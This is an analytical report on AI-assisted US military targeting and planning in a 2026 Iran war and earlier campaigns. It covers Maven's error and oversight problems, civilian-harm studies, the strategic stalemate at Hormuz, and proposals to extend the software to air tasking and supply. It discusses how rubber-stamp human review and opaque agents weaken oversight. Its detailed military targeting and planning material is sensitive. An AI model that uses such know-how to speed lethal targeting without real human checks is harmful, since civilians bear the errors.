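Doubling the number of proposals doubles the mistakes. If the extra work also makes reviewers miss errors twice as often, the mistakes quadruple. Jones told Angelo that AI multiplies errors "by orders of magnitude". Jones is right that errors increase, but an increase that large would take a much larger rise in targets or a near collapse of the checks.

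Reviewers can also become less thorough because they trust the software too much. A person who checks 99 correct recommendations in a row comes to see close checking as a waste of time. When the hundredth is wrong, it looks like all the others, with exact coordinates and a suggested weapon. Rejecting it takes more effort than the one click needed to approve it, and may require an explanation. A second reviewer helps little if both rely on the same old database.

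Kane and Chaudhry give an example from 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, which had led their operators to trust them. A Pentagon review found that operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions failed. Patriot crews sometimes have only seconds to decide, so the comparison fits urgent targets best. The staff can take longer over a fixed target, such as a building, if their commander allows it.

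The overall pace in Iran did not make checking impossible. At a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, a team with 20 people always on duty could have spent almost half an hour of one person's time on each, far more than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer described spending on some targets in Gaza. The real number of reviewers is not public, and much of the checking should have happened before the war.

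The real error rate is also unknown. Apart from Minab, the UN mission examined a US strike in the city of Lamerd that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. Two such cases among 13,000 targets would be about 0.015 percent, but that is a minimum because the mission did not investigate every strike and Iran's internet shutdown limited what outsiders could learn.

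Kane and Chaudhry claim that nobody "inside or outside the program" can say how many of Maven's identifications in the campaign were correct. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and neither of them can know what classified records contain. Their claim is better supported for public information, since the latest published accuracy figures are from 2024. In those figures, Maven did much worse than human analysts. They also report that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025.

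The same worry came up in Washington on September 16, 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group within Congress. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said an approval button "alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the time, information or authority to disagree. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a faster kill chain makes it hard to tell afterward whether anyone really thought about a strike.

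These arguments were not based on measurements. But Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, made the practical suggestion that Pentagon officials ask whether investigators can audit a system's decisions afterward. If Maven recorded which images a reviewer had opened and for how long, investigators could answer Klasing's question for each strike.

### Airwars and the early use of Maven in Somalia

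In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, examined whether an earlier version of Maven had made strikes safer. The study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at a base there.

The figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study, allow a rough breakdown.

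| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a rise that small could be due to chance.

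Maven's role in the increase is even harder to determine. Shortly before the software arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration dropped a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Those changes could explain the whole increase. Analysts in Somalia may also have used Maven little at first, since by Manson's account they soon gave up on its flickering labels. The Pentagon does not say which strikes involved AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes firm conclusions nearly impossible.

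The study therefore does not show that Maven killed more civilians, only that nothing in the records supports the promise that AI would reduce harm. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months, but only the Pentagon has the data to do this.

Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, known as Barakat. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which gave people the chance to wrongly judge it a threat.

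### Using AI to check targets

The best reply to these objections is that AI can improve the checks as well as speed up the strikes. Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff left a lot of information unexamined because they had too few analysts. Some of that information might have shown that a target was a mistake. If software does the sorting, the same analysts can spend more time on doubtful cases. Palantir also says its technology is critical to protecting civilians, though the statement Bot Mutiny quotes includes no data.

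The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. In Minab, such a program could have found evidence like the school's website and the wall around the school.

A program that flags possible targeting mistakes would not have to be very accurate to be worthwhile. In the hypothetical campaign with 130 wrong targets out of 13,000, a program that flagged 80 percent of the wrong targets and 5 percent of the rest would flag about 750, including 104 of the mistakes. If each took an hour to check, two or three analysts working eight-hour days could check them all over 38 days. If they recognized every mistake they saw, 26 wrong targets would be left instead of 130.

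The check would work less well for fleeting targets, because a truck has no website to look up and may be gone in an hour. For fixed targets it would take very little time, and a strike on a building can usually wait until the analyst has finished. The commander would still have to choose to use the analysts' time this way, since the same software could free them to prepare another 750 targets instead.

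## March to December 2026: what the Iran war's outcome says about each case

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran before the April ceasefire, but the war was still going on in early December. Iran was attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports. Critics of the war blame an obsession with targets, a lack of strategy, or aims that kept changing. Another question is whether planning software could have warned American leaders that Iran would close the strait.

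### What the United States wanted

Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an analysis from the air campaign's fifth month, lists the official military aims. They concerned Iran's missile forces and factories, its navy and security infrastructure, its support for armed groups abroad, and its nuclear program.

Statements by US and Israeli political leaders suggested that they also wanted a change of regime, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Later the emphasis moved to reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open when the war began. In *The Iran War*, an early opinion piece, Adolph reduced the aims to three: no nuclear bomb, no missile industry or navy, and a new regime. He added that this assumed President Trump had not misspoken.

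After a month of war, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that the administration had started fighting without a clear end state or a workable plan to end the fighting. It called the early objectives a "grab bag" mixed with hopes, including unconditional surrender and a supreme leader of Trump's choosing.

### Where things stood in December

| Aim | What the strikes did | Early December 2026 |
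|---|---|---|
| Destroy missile forces and the navy | Destroyed ships, launchers and factories | Iran still attacks ships and US bases with missiles and drones, and says its mines have hit tankers |
| End the nuclear threat | Hit nuclear sites again, after the bombing of June 2025 | Inspectors cannot enter the sites bombed in 2025 or say where the enriched uranium is |
| Change the regime (implied) | Killed Ali Khamenei | His son Mojtaba is supreme leader |
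| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz (added later) | Hit the forces that threaten shipping | Iran says the strait is closed, and the US military protects some of the ships that still cross |

The nuclear result is the hardest to judge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, but EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the estimate dates from June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing. The agency had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

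The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but it is now harder to assess what remains of the program. Aircraft can destroy a building within minutes of an order, whereas someone has to go inside to find out what was there, and Iran has not let inspectors return.

The two sides give very different figures for traffic through Hormuz. In Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), an Iranian naval commander puts it at five or six ships a day, or about 170 a month, down from more than 3,600 a month before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper says more than 4,000 commercial ships have crossed safely under US protection "in recent months", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer*. If he meant the previous four months, that would be about 1,000 a month.

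Neither figure is a full count, because other ships may cross without protection and some tankers switch off their tracking systems. But Cooper's figure suggests that traffic was well below its prewar level, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that more oil was moving through the strait than before the war.

Attacks on shipping had also increased. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) cites a British maritime center that recorded 53 attacks in and around the strait from March to September, 31 in October, and about 19 in the first 18 days of November. October's total was about four times the monthly average for the previous seven months.

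### A ceasefire, a deal and a second blockade

The April ceasefire stopped the main air campaign but not the conflict at sea. The United States began its blockade on April 13. In June, the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement that Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell oil freely (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The United States then suspended the blockade.

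The agreement broke down within weeks. By late June the two sides were striking each other again, and in mid-July the US military restored the blockade in response to Iranian attacks on ships, according to AP's *U.S. military restores blockade in response to Iran’s attacks on ships* (2026). A 60-day period for negotiating a final deal ended on August 17 without one.

In September Iran offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz under a seven-day plan. In return, it wanted the war ended on all fronts, frozen assets released, and the oil sanctions and blockade lifted, according to AFP's *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war* (2026). Edwards (2026) reported in *Why Trump rejected Iran’s Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open* that Trump rejected Iran's terms but kept talking. On December 4 the head of Iran's security council ruled out concessions over the strait,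 according to Sputnik's *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The next day Iran's foreign minister said the September plan was still available.

By then the fighting around Hormuz was the heaviest since the summer. The New York Times reported that Iran had hit at least 15 commercial ships under American protection in the second half of November, and that US forces had suffered more damage than the Pentagon had disclosed (quoted in Political Wire, *Iran Strikes Ships and U.S. Drones in Hormuz*, 2026). On December 4 a US F-16 went down near the strait. The Pentagon reportedly suspected an Iranian missile (Khalil, *Hormuz Is Burning and the Blockade Is Leaking*, 2026).

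### Ends, ways and means

Just Security analyzes the campaign with a framework that US Army colonel Arthur Lykke set out in 1989. Lykke compared strategy to a stool with three legs: ends (the objectives), ways (the plans for reaching them) and means (the forces and supplies). Risk grows as the legs become more uneven. The framework helps separate what air power did from what political leaders asked of it.

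US aircraft quickly gained control of the air over Iran and hit targets across the country at the same time, which disrupted Iran's command. Just Security judges the campaign tactically impressive.

The campaign's aims kept changing, and air power could not achieve some of them. An air strike can kill a supreme leader, for example, but it cannot choose his successor. Just Security describes Ali Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, as at least as hardline as his father, and says the Revolutionary Guards may have grown stronger. It also argues that killing Ali Khamenei on the first night used up the campaign's greatest leverage before bargaining began. Once Iran's rulers believed the regime's survival was at stake, they had good reason to endure almost anything else.

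Under US Air Force doctrine, planners should start with an objective, then work out the effect they need, and only then choose targets. According to Just Security, the early strikes followed this order, but the campaign drifted toward wearing down Iranian forces in general. The campaign also went from one overwhelming blow to bursts of strikes with pauses between them, which gave Iran time to recover.

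The effort to reopen the Strait of Hormuz shows how destroying many weapons can fail to produce the intended effect. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape studied more than 30 air campaigns and found that bombing coerces best when it convinces an enemy that its strategy cannot work. Iran is unusually hard to convince of this in Hormuz, because it only has to keep the crossing dangerous enough to deter shipowners.

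If 1,000 ships crossed in October and all 31 attacks that month were on ships making the crossing, the risk was about 3 percent per trip. At that rate, a tanker that crossed twice a month for a year would have about a 53 percent chance of being attacked at least once. If US strikes prevented two-thirds of the attacks, the chance would still be about 22 percent. The air force could count that reduction as a great success, but many owners would still keep their ships away.

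The means to fight the war became a problem later. In August, Just Security reported concern about shrinking stocks of munitions and of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones.

### Was the advantage of speed wasted?

Palantir's Shyam Sankar gave the most favorable assessment of the software, saying AI had made the campaign "substantially more productive". RUSI, which has no commercial interest in the software, also says the pace of precision strikes was unprecedented in modern US history and that AI seemingly made it possible. Even allowing for the months of preparation, it is reasonable to believe the software helped staff handle more targets.

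Productivity here means targets per day or per analyst, so the claim can be true even if the campaign did not achieve its aims. The case for speed also depends on the additional strikes bringing a commander closer to those aims, and the results in Hormuz and at the nuclear sites give little support for that.

Just Security offers a more specific explanation of what went wrong, using John Boyd's idea of acting faster than an enemy can respond. It argues that the opening strikes did get ahead of Iran's decisions, but the United States had not planned a follow-on operation to exploit the confusion, and Iran soon recovered. In 2003, by contrast, early attacks on Iraq's leadership and security services helped coalition forces attack the Republican Guard sooner, and an invading army was in position to take advantage.

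The fighting at sea since November is a fairer test of fast targeting than the first day, because many of the targets, such as mobile launchers, drones and small boats, can be hit only briefly. US officials told The New York Times that American aircraft had repeatedly struck missile sites and air defenses along the coast in the previous two weeks. The Jerusalem Post reported that the strikes had not yet reduced attacks on shipping.

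That result counts against the case for speed, but two weeks is a short time. Without the strikes, Iran might have hit many more ships. US forces were also shooting down about a dozen Iranian drones a day, and defending a ship from a drone leaves no time for a long staff process. The number of launchers US forces destroyed before they could fire would be a useful measure, but the Pentagon has refused to comment on its battle damage assessments.

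### "Targetry" and the lack of a strategy

In March, James Mattis, a retired Marine general who was Trump's first defense secretary, made the best-known criticism of the campaign. In Axios' *We're in a tough spot* (2026), he called the strategic objectives "murky" and said that "targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy". He also predicted that if Trump declared victory and pulled back, Iran would claim to own the strait and might tax every ship that used it.

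Max Boot, a military historian, made a similar complaint in Lindsay and Boot's *The Strategy Gap in Iran, With Max Boot*, a podcast from the third week of the war. He said there was no objective measure of whether the campaign was succeeding. When a war has no such measure, people can easily use the number of targets struck instead, though that number can only go up. CENTCOM's fact sheets displayed it prominently.

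In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, defense analyst John Arquilla puts more of the blame on AI and the people who want it. He criticizes the US Air Force's "obsession with high operating tempo". He writes that generals and other Pentagon officials have told him they hope AI will finally let strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's homeland) win wars. He thinks the war in Iran showed again that strategic bombing cannot do this.

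Arquilla's examples suggest that AI is not the root of the problem. The United States flattened North Korean cities in the 1950s and dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany, and neither campaign brought victory. American leaders relied too heavily on bombing even when analysts studied photographs by hand. Faster software could have encouraged the same mistake by making a large campaign look easy, but nobody has shown that Trump's advisers would have chosen a different war without it.

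His estimate of just under three minutes of attention per target is also too simple, because he assumes that a single team reviewed every target on the day of the strike.

Arquilla accepts speed in some uses. He wants the military to use AI for drones that support troops and ships, for managing surveillance in battle, and for supply and maintenance. He notes that weeks of strategic bombing in Afghanistan in 2001 did not defeat the Taliban, who fell after American aircraft began supporting local fighters on the ground. This fits Just Security's point about the missing follow-on operation, since fast strikes are worth more when another force is ready to use the opening they create.

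Mattis is therefore right that the number of strikes did not make up for the lack of a strategy. There is less support for the stronger claim that fast targeting caused or concealed that lack. Mattis, Boot and the Middle East Institute all pointed out the missing strategy within about a month, so the problem was not well hidden.

### How well people had foreseen the closure of Hormuz

The case for longer-range planning seems to fit this war well, because Iran adapted and US weapons stocks shrank. A planning tool might have shown before February 28 that Iran would respond to an attack by closing the strait, and that the United States could not easily reopen it.

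But the US learned decades ago, long before it had AI software to consult, that Iran could cheaply disrupt shipping in the Gulf. During the Iran–Iraq War, Iran attacked tankers and laid mines there. In 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers, and one of them hit a mine on the first convoy.

Another warning came from Millennium Challenge, a US war game in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of a fictional country in the Persian Gulf and used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American ships in the simulation. The organizers overruled this useful result by refloating the fleet and limiting what he could do for the rest of the exercise.

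Experts and commanders had also publicly discussed whether Iran could block the strait. In 2008 the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge estimated in the journal *International Security* that Iran could halt or impede traffic for a month or more. In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on television that Iran could block the strait for a time and that the United States would reopen it.

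The most direct claim about the 2026 war comes from Just Security, which says that US military leaders anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but that "political decision-makers rejected the premise." It makes this claim in one sentence, without details of who gave the warning or how firmly. If this is accurate, a program that predicted the closure would mostly have repeated a warning that political leaders had already rejected. Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive also went ahead despite the war games' warnings about minefields.

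### What a planning tool could still have added

The warnings were more accurate about whether Iran would close the strait than about how long the disruption would last. Talmadge's "month or more" was a minimum, and Dempsey expected the United States to reopen the strait. By early December, nine months after the first strikes, Iran was attacking ships more often than in the spring. Planners could have used software to compare how many escorts, mine-clearing ships and interceptors a two-week closure and a nine-month one would require.

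The forecast would have been hard to get right, because each side kept changing its methods. The United States helped arrange for small tankers to cross the strait with their tracking systems off and transfer their oil to larger ships on the other side. Iran responded by attacking more of the ships. One analyst described this to ABC News as "a cycle of adaptation and counter-adaptation". A simulation could include the first move, if someone thought of it, and perhaps the reply, but the third and fourth moves would be mostly guesses.

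Replanning during the war might therefore have been more useful than one long forecast before it. When attacks rose in October, a tool could have compared adding escorts, changing the route, striking the coast and pausing the blockade, and estimated the ships and weapons each would need. These estimates would cover only a few weeks, so they would be easier to check and correct. They would not show whether pausing the blockade would persuade Iran to reach an agreement or encourage it to demand more.

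A planning tool might also have helped commanders prepare for something that political leaders considered unlikely. A staff can make a detailed contingency plan without persuading the president that it will be needed. If software cut the work from months to days, commanders would have less reason to leave it undone. But sending mine-clearing ships to the Gulf in advance would still have required approval and spare ships.

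The war showed that good foresight would have been valuable, but it didn't show that AI could have supplied it, and it provides no direct evidence about existing products. Thunderforge went first to commands other than CENTCOM, which directed the war against Iran. CENTCOM's planners may have used the planning tools in the Maven Smart System, but no public account describes what those tools predicted about Hormuz.

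### The drain on weapons

Weapons shortages are easier to predict than an enemy's choices, because planners know roughly how many weapons they have and how fast factories can replace them. They are less sure how long a war will last. The administration promised a campaign of weeks. A planner who assumed five weeks and had enough interceptors for ten would have reported a comfortable margin. By December 5 the war had lasted 40 weeks, although the fighting had often paused.

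Software given the five-week assumption would have produced the same margin faster. To be useful, it would have had to test other war lengths without being asked. It could then have shown commanders in which week they would have to ration interceptors and how many would be left for a war elsewhere. The calculation is simple, but a large staff may never do it if everyone works from the official estimate.

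The reported drone losses give some idea of how expensive a longer war could be. The New York Times reported that the US had lost 69 drones since February, including roughly a quarter of its Reapers, large armed drones that cost more than $20 million each. Khalil notes that the Pentagon has not confirmed these losses. If all 69 were Reapers, replacing them would cost at least $1.4 billion. The losses also make surveillance harder, since forces use Reapers to watch for the launchers and boats they want to strike. Over a long campaign, such losses can gradually slow the fast targeting that the campaign depends on.

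Shooting down a dozen Iranian drones a day comes to about 360 a month. Whether that strains US stocks depends on the weapon used. Gunfire is cheap, but a large air defense missile can cost many times as much as the drone and take years to replace. Software that planned two months ahead might reserve the large missiles for harder targets, at a slightly higher risk now. It would not need to forecast Iran's politics to do this.

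### Aims that no software sets

Some critics think the fault lay above the military. The Bulwark's *Iran Gets a Vote in This War* warns that even the most powerful military can fight without a clear direction when political leaders' goals don't match military planners' methods. A 2026 Small Wars Journal summary of an argument by James Dubik, a retired Army general, distinguishes fighting a war from waging one. American forces won every tactical engagement in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet the United States lost two of those wars and had only limited success in the third.

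This explains more of the outcome in Iran than any argument about software does. Neither faster strikes nor better forecasts could determine whether Trump wanted a new government in Tehran, a nuclear agreement with the existing one, or just a weaker enemy. Those aims require different campaigns. A nuclear agreement, for example, requires someone in Iran with the authority to sign it and keep it, which is one reason US doctrine urges caution about killing an enemy's national leaders.

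Dubik also names weak decision-making within the government as a separate failure, and planning software might have had some influence on that. A staff could have used it to show the president two courses of action, one for changing the regime and one for reaching an agreement, and that killing Khamenei would help the first and probably damage the second. The president would still have had to choose, but the conflict between the two aims would have been harder to miss. Experienced advisers could have made the same point in a page, and some may have.

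The lack of a settled aim is also a technical problem for planning tools, which need some way to score plans. If Boot is right that this war had no objective measure of success, someone would have had to invent one, and so set the war's aim, before the software could compare plans. More strikes would score higher if the measure were destroyed launchers, while a deal to end the blockade might score higher if it were ships crossing safely.

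## Since mid-2026: extending targeting software to supply, air tasking and longer plans

The Pentagon might not have to choose between faster targeting and longer-range planning if the same software could help with both. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the most detailed case for extending such software in *Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 CSET study. They argue that a system like Maven could help with almost any work in which staff gather a lot of scattered data, make decisions and send out orders. Their two examples are scheduling each day's air missions and supplying artillery ammunition. They acknowledge that the systems they describe do not exist, so both proposals are untested.

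### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

An air tasking order covers one day of flying, and detailed work on it begins 72 hours before that day. A headquarters is therefore usually preparing about three orders while crews fly a fourth. The stages of preparing an order overlap because planners start choosing weapons before the target list is final.

| Hours before flying begins | Work | Result | What software might do |
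|---|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into directions for the day | Air operations directive | Outside the study |
| 60 to 36 | Develop, propose and rank targets | Final target list | Replace spreadsheets and slides with one shared record |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons, then assign and schedule aircraft | Master air attack plan | Gather data on weapons and crews, and draft the schedule |
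| 18 to 12 | Add refueling, call signs, radio frequencies and other details | Air tasking order | Write the documents for people to check |

The flying day itself lasts 24 hours, so an aircraft may not strike a target until three or four days after the commander's guidance.

The target list locks 36 hours ahead because nearly all the later work depends on it. Planners match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft that can get past the air defenses, and the aircraft to a qualified crew. They also have to arrange tankers and often escorts, jamming and surveillance.

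Suppose a commander adds a distant radar site to the target list 30 hours before flying begins. The two jets best suited to strike it have to drop another mission and need more fuel. A tanker moves to meet them, so the aircraft that were going to refuel from it need a different tanker, and some of them may then miss their escorts. Planners can work through one change like this by hand, but not for dozens of targets in the time available.

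Dynamic targeting does not solve the problem either, because commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it. When a large group of known targets suddenly becomes urgent, it is too late to include them in the planned strikes, and there are too many for dynamic targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that one of them saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Franks had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen existing targets that had become priorities.

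### Which steps software could shorten

The simplest improvement is a single shared target list. Different headquarters often keep their own copies of the same spreadsheets and slides, so if one moves a building to the no-strike list, another may still have an old copy that shows it as a target. A shared list would prevent that mistake, but it would not have corrected the record of the school in Minab, which was wrong at its source.

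Software could save the most time in scheduling. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the task to what FedEx, UPS and Amazon do with software that assigns packages to vehicles and replans when an urgent one arrives. They think a program could draft the day's schedule in minutes. With review and revisions, the work might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, but the Air Force's 2024 manual gives much the same timeline.

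Choosing weapons and planning each mission would still require experienced people. Squadrons usually promise a set number of flights a day with a general-purpose load. If a target needs an unusual weapon, planners ask the squadron whether it has one and a crew trained to use it. Software could answer those questions, but the two researchers doubt that it could reliably do the tactical planning. The DASH experiments support their doubt, since one tool chose an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud.

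They write that the steps software could speed up take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure adds up the length of each stage, so it counts the 12-hour overlap twice. The steps run from 60 hours before flying to 12 hours before, which is 48 hours. If software did them instantly, the cycle would still take a day, with 12 hours for the guidance and 12 between the finished order and the first flights. If software halved the 48 hours, the cycle would take two days instead of three. This would be very useful, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold saving in staff that the XVIII Airborne Corps reported for targeting.

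The closest published test is the third round of DASH, in which programs drafted plans that included fuel, routes and supporting aircraft. A real air tasking order covers these details for hundreds of targets whose missions compete for the same tankers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list seven newer Air Force planning tools, and as far as they know only one, KRADOS, uses live data in working air headquarters.

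### Faster guns need more shells

The second example is ammunition resupply. Artillery that uses Maven to find targets faster also uses up its ammunition faster. To resupply it, staff forecast how much the guns will fire, find out how much each unit has left, order more, and plan the delivery. Maven already holds the planned targets, which help with the forecast, but the reports that units send on their stocks have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

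Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding data on stocks, trucks, drivers and road conditions to Maven. The software could then suggest delivery routes and keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send at any time.

In a hypothetical example, an artillery unit can store 600 shells and fires 100 a day. A delivery arrives three days after the staff start planning it, so they must start when 300 shells are left. If better targeting doubles the rate of fire, they must start when the unit still has all 600, and with any delay it will run out of shells. If software then removes one day of paperwork, they can wait until 400 are left, which is still earlier than the 300 at the original rate of fire.

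If the depot can send only 100 shells a day on average, a fully stocked unit firing 200 a day will run out after six days, even with faster paperwork. But the software could warn the commander on the first day, leaving time to save shells for the most important targets. Ukraine's gunners had to choose which targets were worth their shells in 2023.

### How far this joins the two cases

Both examples are mainly about speed. The air tasking cycle extends three or four days ahead, and units' supply reports include forecasts of their needs for at most the next 72 hours. At a joint headquarters, long-range planners don't handle either task.

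A staff can spend the time it saves in different ways. If the air tasking cycle took two days instead of three, a commander could issue guidance a day later, with fresher information. Or the headquarters could keep the three-day cycle and use the extra day to compare several plans. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the same point about ammunition, where staff could respond sooner or spend longer exploring alternatives. They also warn that leaders may use the software to justify cutting the time and people available for difficult judgments.

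A shorter cycle also means planners don't have to predict as far ahead. They have to guess where a mobile air defense unit will be in two days instead of three, and that guess will usually be better. Speed can therefore replace some foresight, but only where staff work causes the delay. Faster software would not have shortened the eight months Ukraine needed to prepare brigades for its 2023 offensive, and it would not shorten the years it can take to replace interceptors.

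The first 12 hours of the cycle matter most for the argument about strategy, because that is when staff turn the commander's aims into directions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco leave this stage for a later paper. In the war with Iran, the most serious problems were with the aims themselves, so the software they propose would mostly have helped the United States carry out the same campaign more efficiently.

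The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that longer-range work was lagging. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying "We're really good at that" about tactical uses of AI. Stanley said the Pentagon was not good at connecting supply data back to manufacturers, which it would need to do to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. Smack's longest planning period covers about the same range. Stanley had good reason to praise Maven, and did, so the admission is strong evidence that the software did not yet combine faster targeting with longer-range planning.

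### Maven's growth in 2026

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the same conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Mazol linked the growth to the Iran war, but the war may not have made Maven spread any faster. CSIS reports Palantir's claim that the number of users had been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 50,000 users in January would have become about 126,000 by September.

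In August 2025, the U.S. Marine Corps said that a license gave Maven to "all Marines". Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, explains that this earlier license covered only certain commands, on one classified network. A new agreement that took effect on October 1, 2026, covers every command, including the reserves, on any suitable network.

About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training meeting, or roughly 3 percent of those on active duty. That number will probably rise under the new license. But it is a poor measure of how much Marines use the software for targeting or campaign planning, because they have also moved their routine situation reports into Maven.

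### Target options in seconds

The Pentagon's newest targeting tool, Agent Network, focuses on speed. Launched in June 2026, it uses AI agents to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as suppliers. The first partners are the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

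The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. A commander still decides, but the agents determine which developments to flag and how to describe the options. If they leave out a good option, or the reason a target is doubtful, the commander may never know.

The June announcement covers battle management, decision support and targeting, but not campaign planning, which the Pentagon also promised in its January AI strategy. An agent that constantly monitors for important changes could help planners notice when an assumption has failed, as Deep Green was supposed to do. So far, the Pentagon has advertised only the speed of turning intelligence into options.

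Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports two kinds of doubt. One comes from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it handles, and will make something up if a task needs more. The limit is real, but it is a weak reason to expect agents to fail at this work, because an agent can work through a problem in many steps or pass the calculation to an ordinary program.

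The more serious doubt is whether the Pentagon can oversee its agents in practice. An intelligence security official from outside the program said that many Pentagon offices were building their own agents and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge. The official thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If three agents examine the same poor report and each passes it on, a commander could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

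An intelligence official quoted by CSIS estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together these would make it 50 times faster, but the official gave no measurements. A gain that large would also put much more pressure on human review.

### Transportation Command's wartime apps

US Transportation Command, which adopted DART during the Gulf War buildup, again built software during an operation. When the Iran war began, it moved data scientists from another building onto the floor of its operations center. Officers described the tools they needed, and the data scientists had to deliver a first version within 24 hours. They made about 33 apps in the first two weeks, according to Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

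One of them read incoming State Department cables and summarized those likely to affect transport, such as reports that a country might restrict flights over its territory or access to its bases. Another summarized the previous day's movements for the commander, including how many were late. It produced this summary in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take a team of four or five people hours.

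The daily summary saves time, but it describes past events. The cable app could help with planning, because an early warning that a country may close its airspace gives staff time to arrange another route. Samuelson did not say how often its warnings were useful or whether it missed any important cables. Some of the 33 apps were still in use in November, which is reasonable for prototypes made in a day, but the total is weak evidence of how much the apps helped.

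General Randall Reed, who leads the command, describes its longer-term aim in DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) as a change from "vulnerable, predictable routing" to randomized "push logistics", in which supplies go out before units ask for them. To do this well, staff would have to forecast what each unit will need.

Reed's plan also shows a limit to the comparison with FedEx. A delivery company wants the cheapest route every time, but an enemy can learn a route that never changes. If one road takes 10 hours and another takes 14, choosing between them at random adds two hours to the average trip. The delay may be worthwhile if it keeps the enemy from knowing where to wait. A military planning tool would need to count unpredictability as a benefit, which requires some judgment about what the enemy can see.

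Hlad (2026), in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*, reports that the Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theater of war. Together with Reed's plan, this suggests that software for longer-range planning may first become useful in supply, since staff can measure stocks and travel times much more easily than an enemy's intentions.

### What the budget shows

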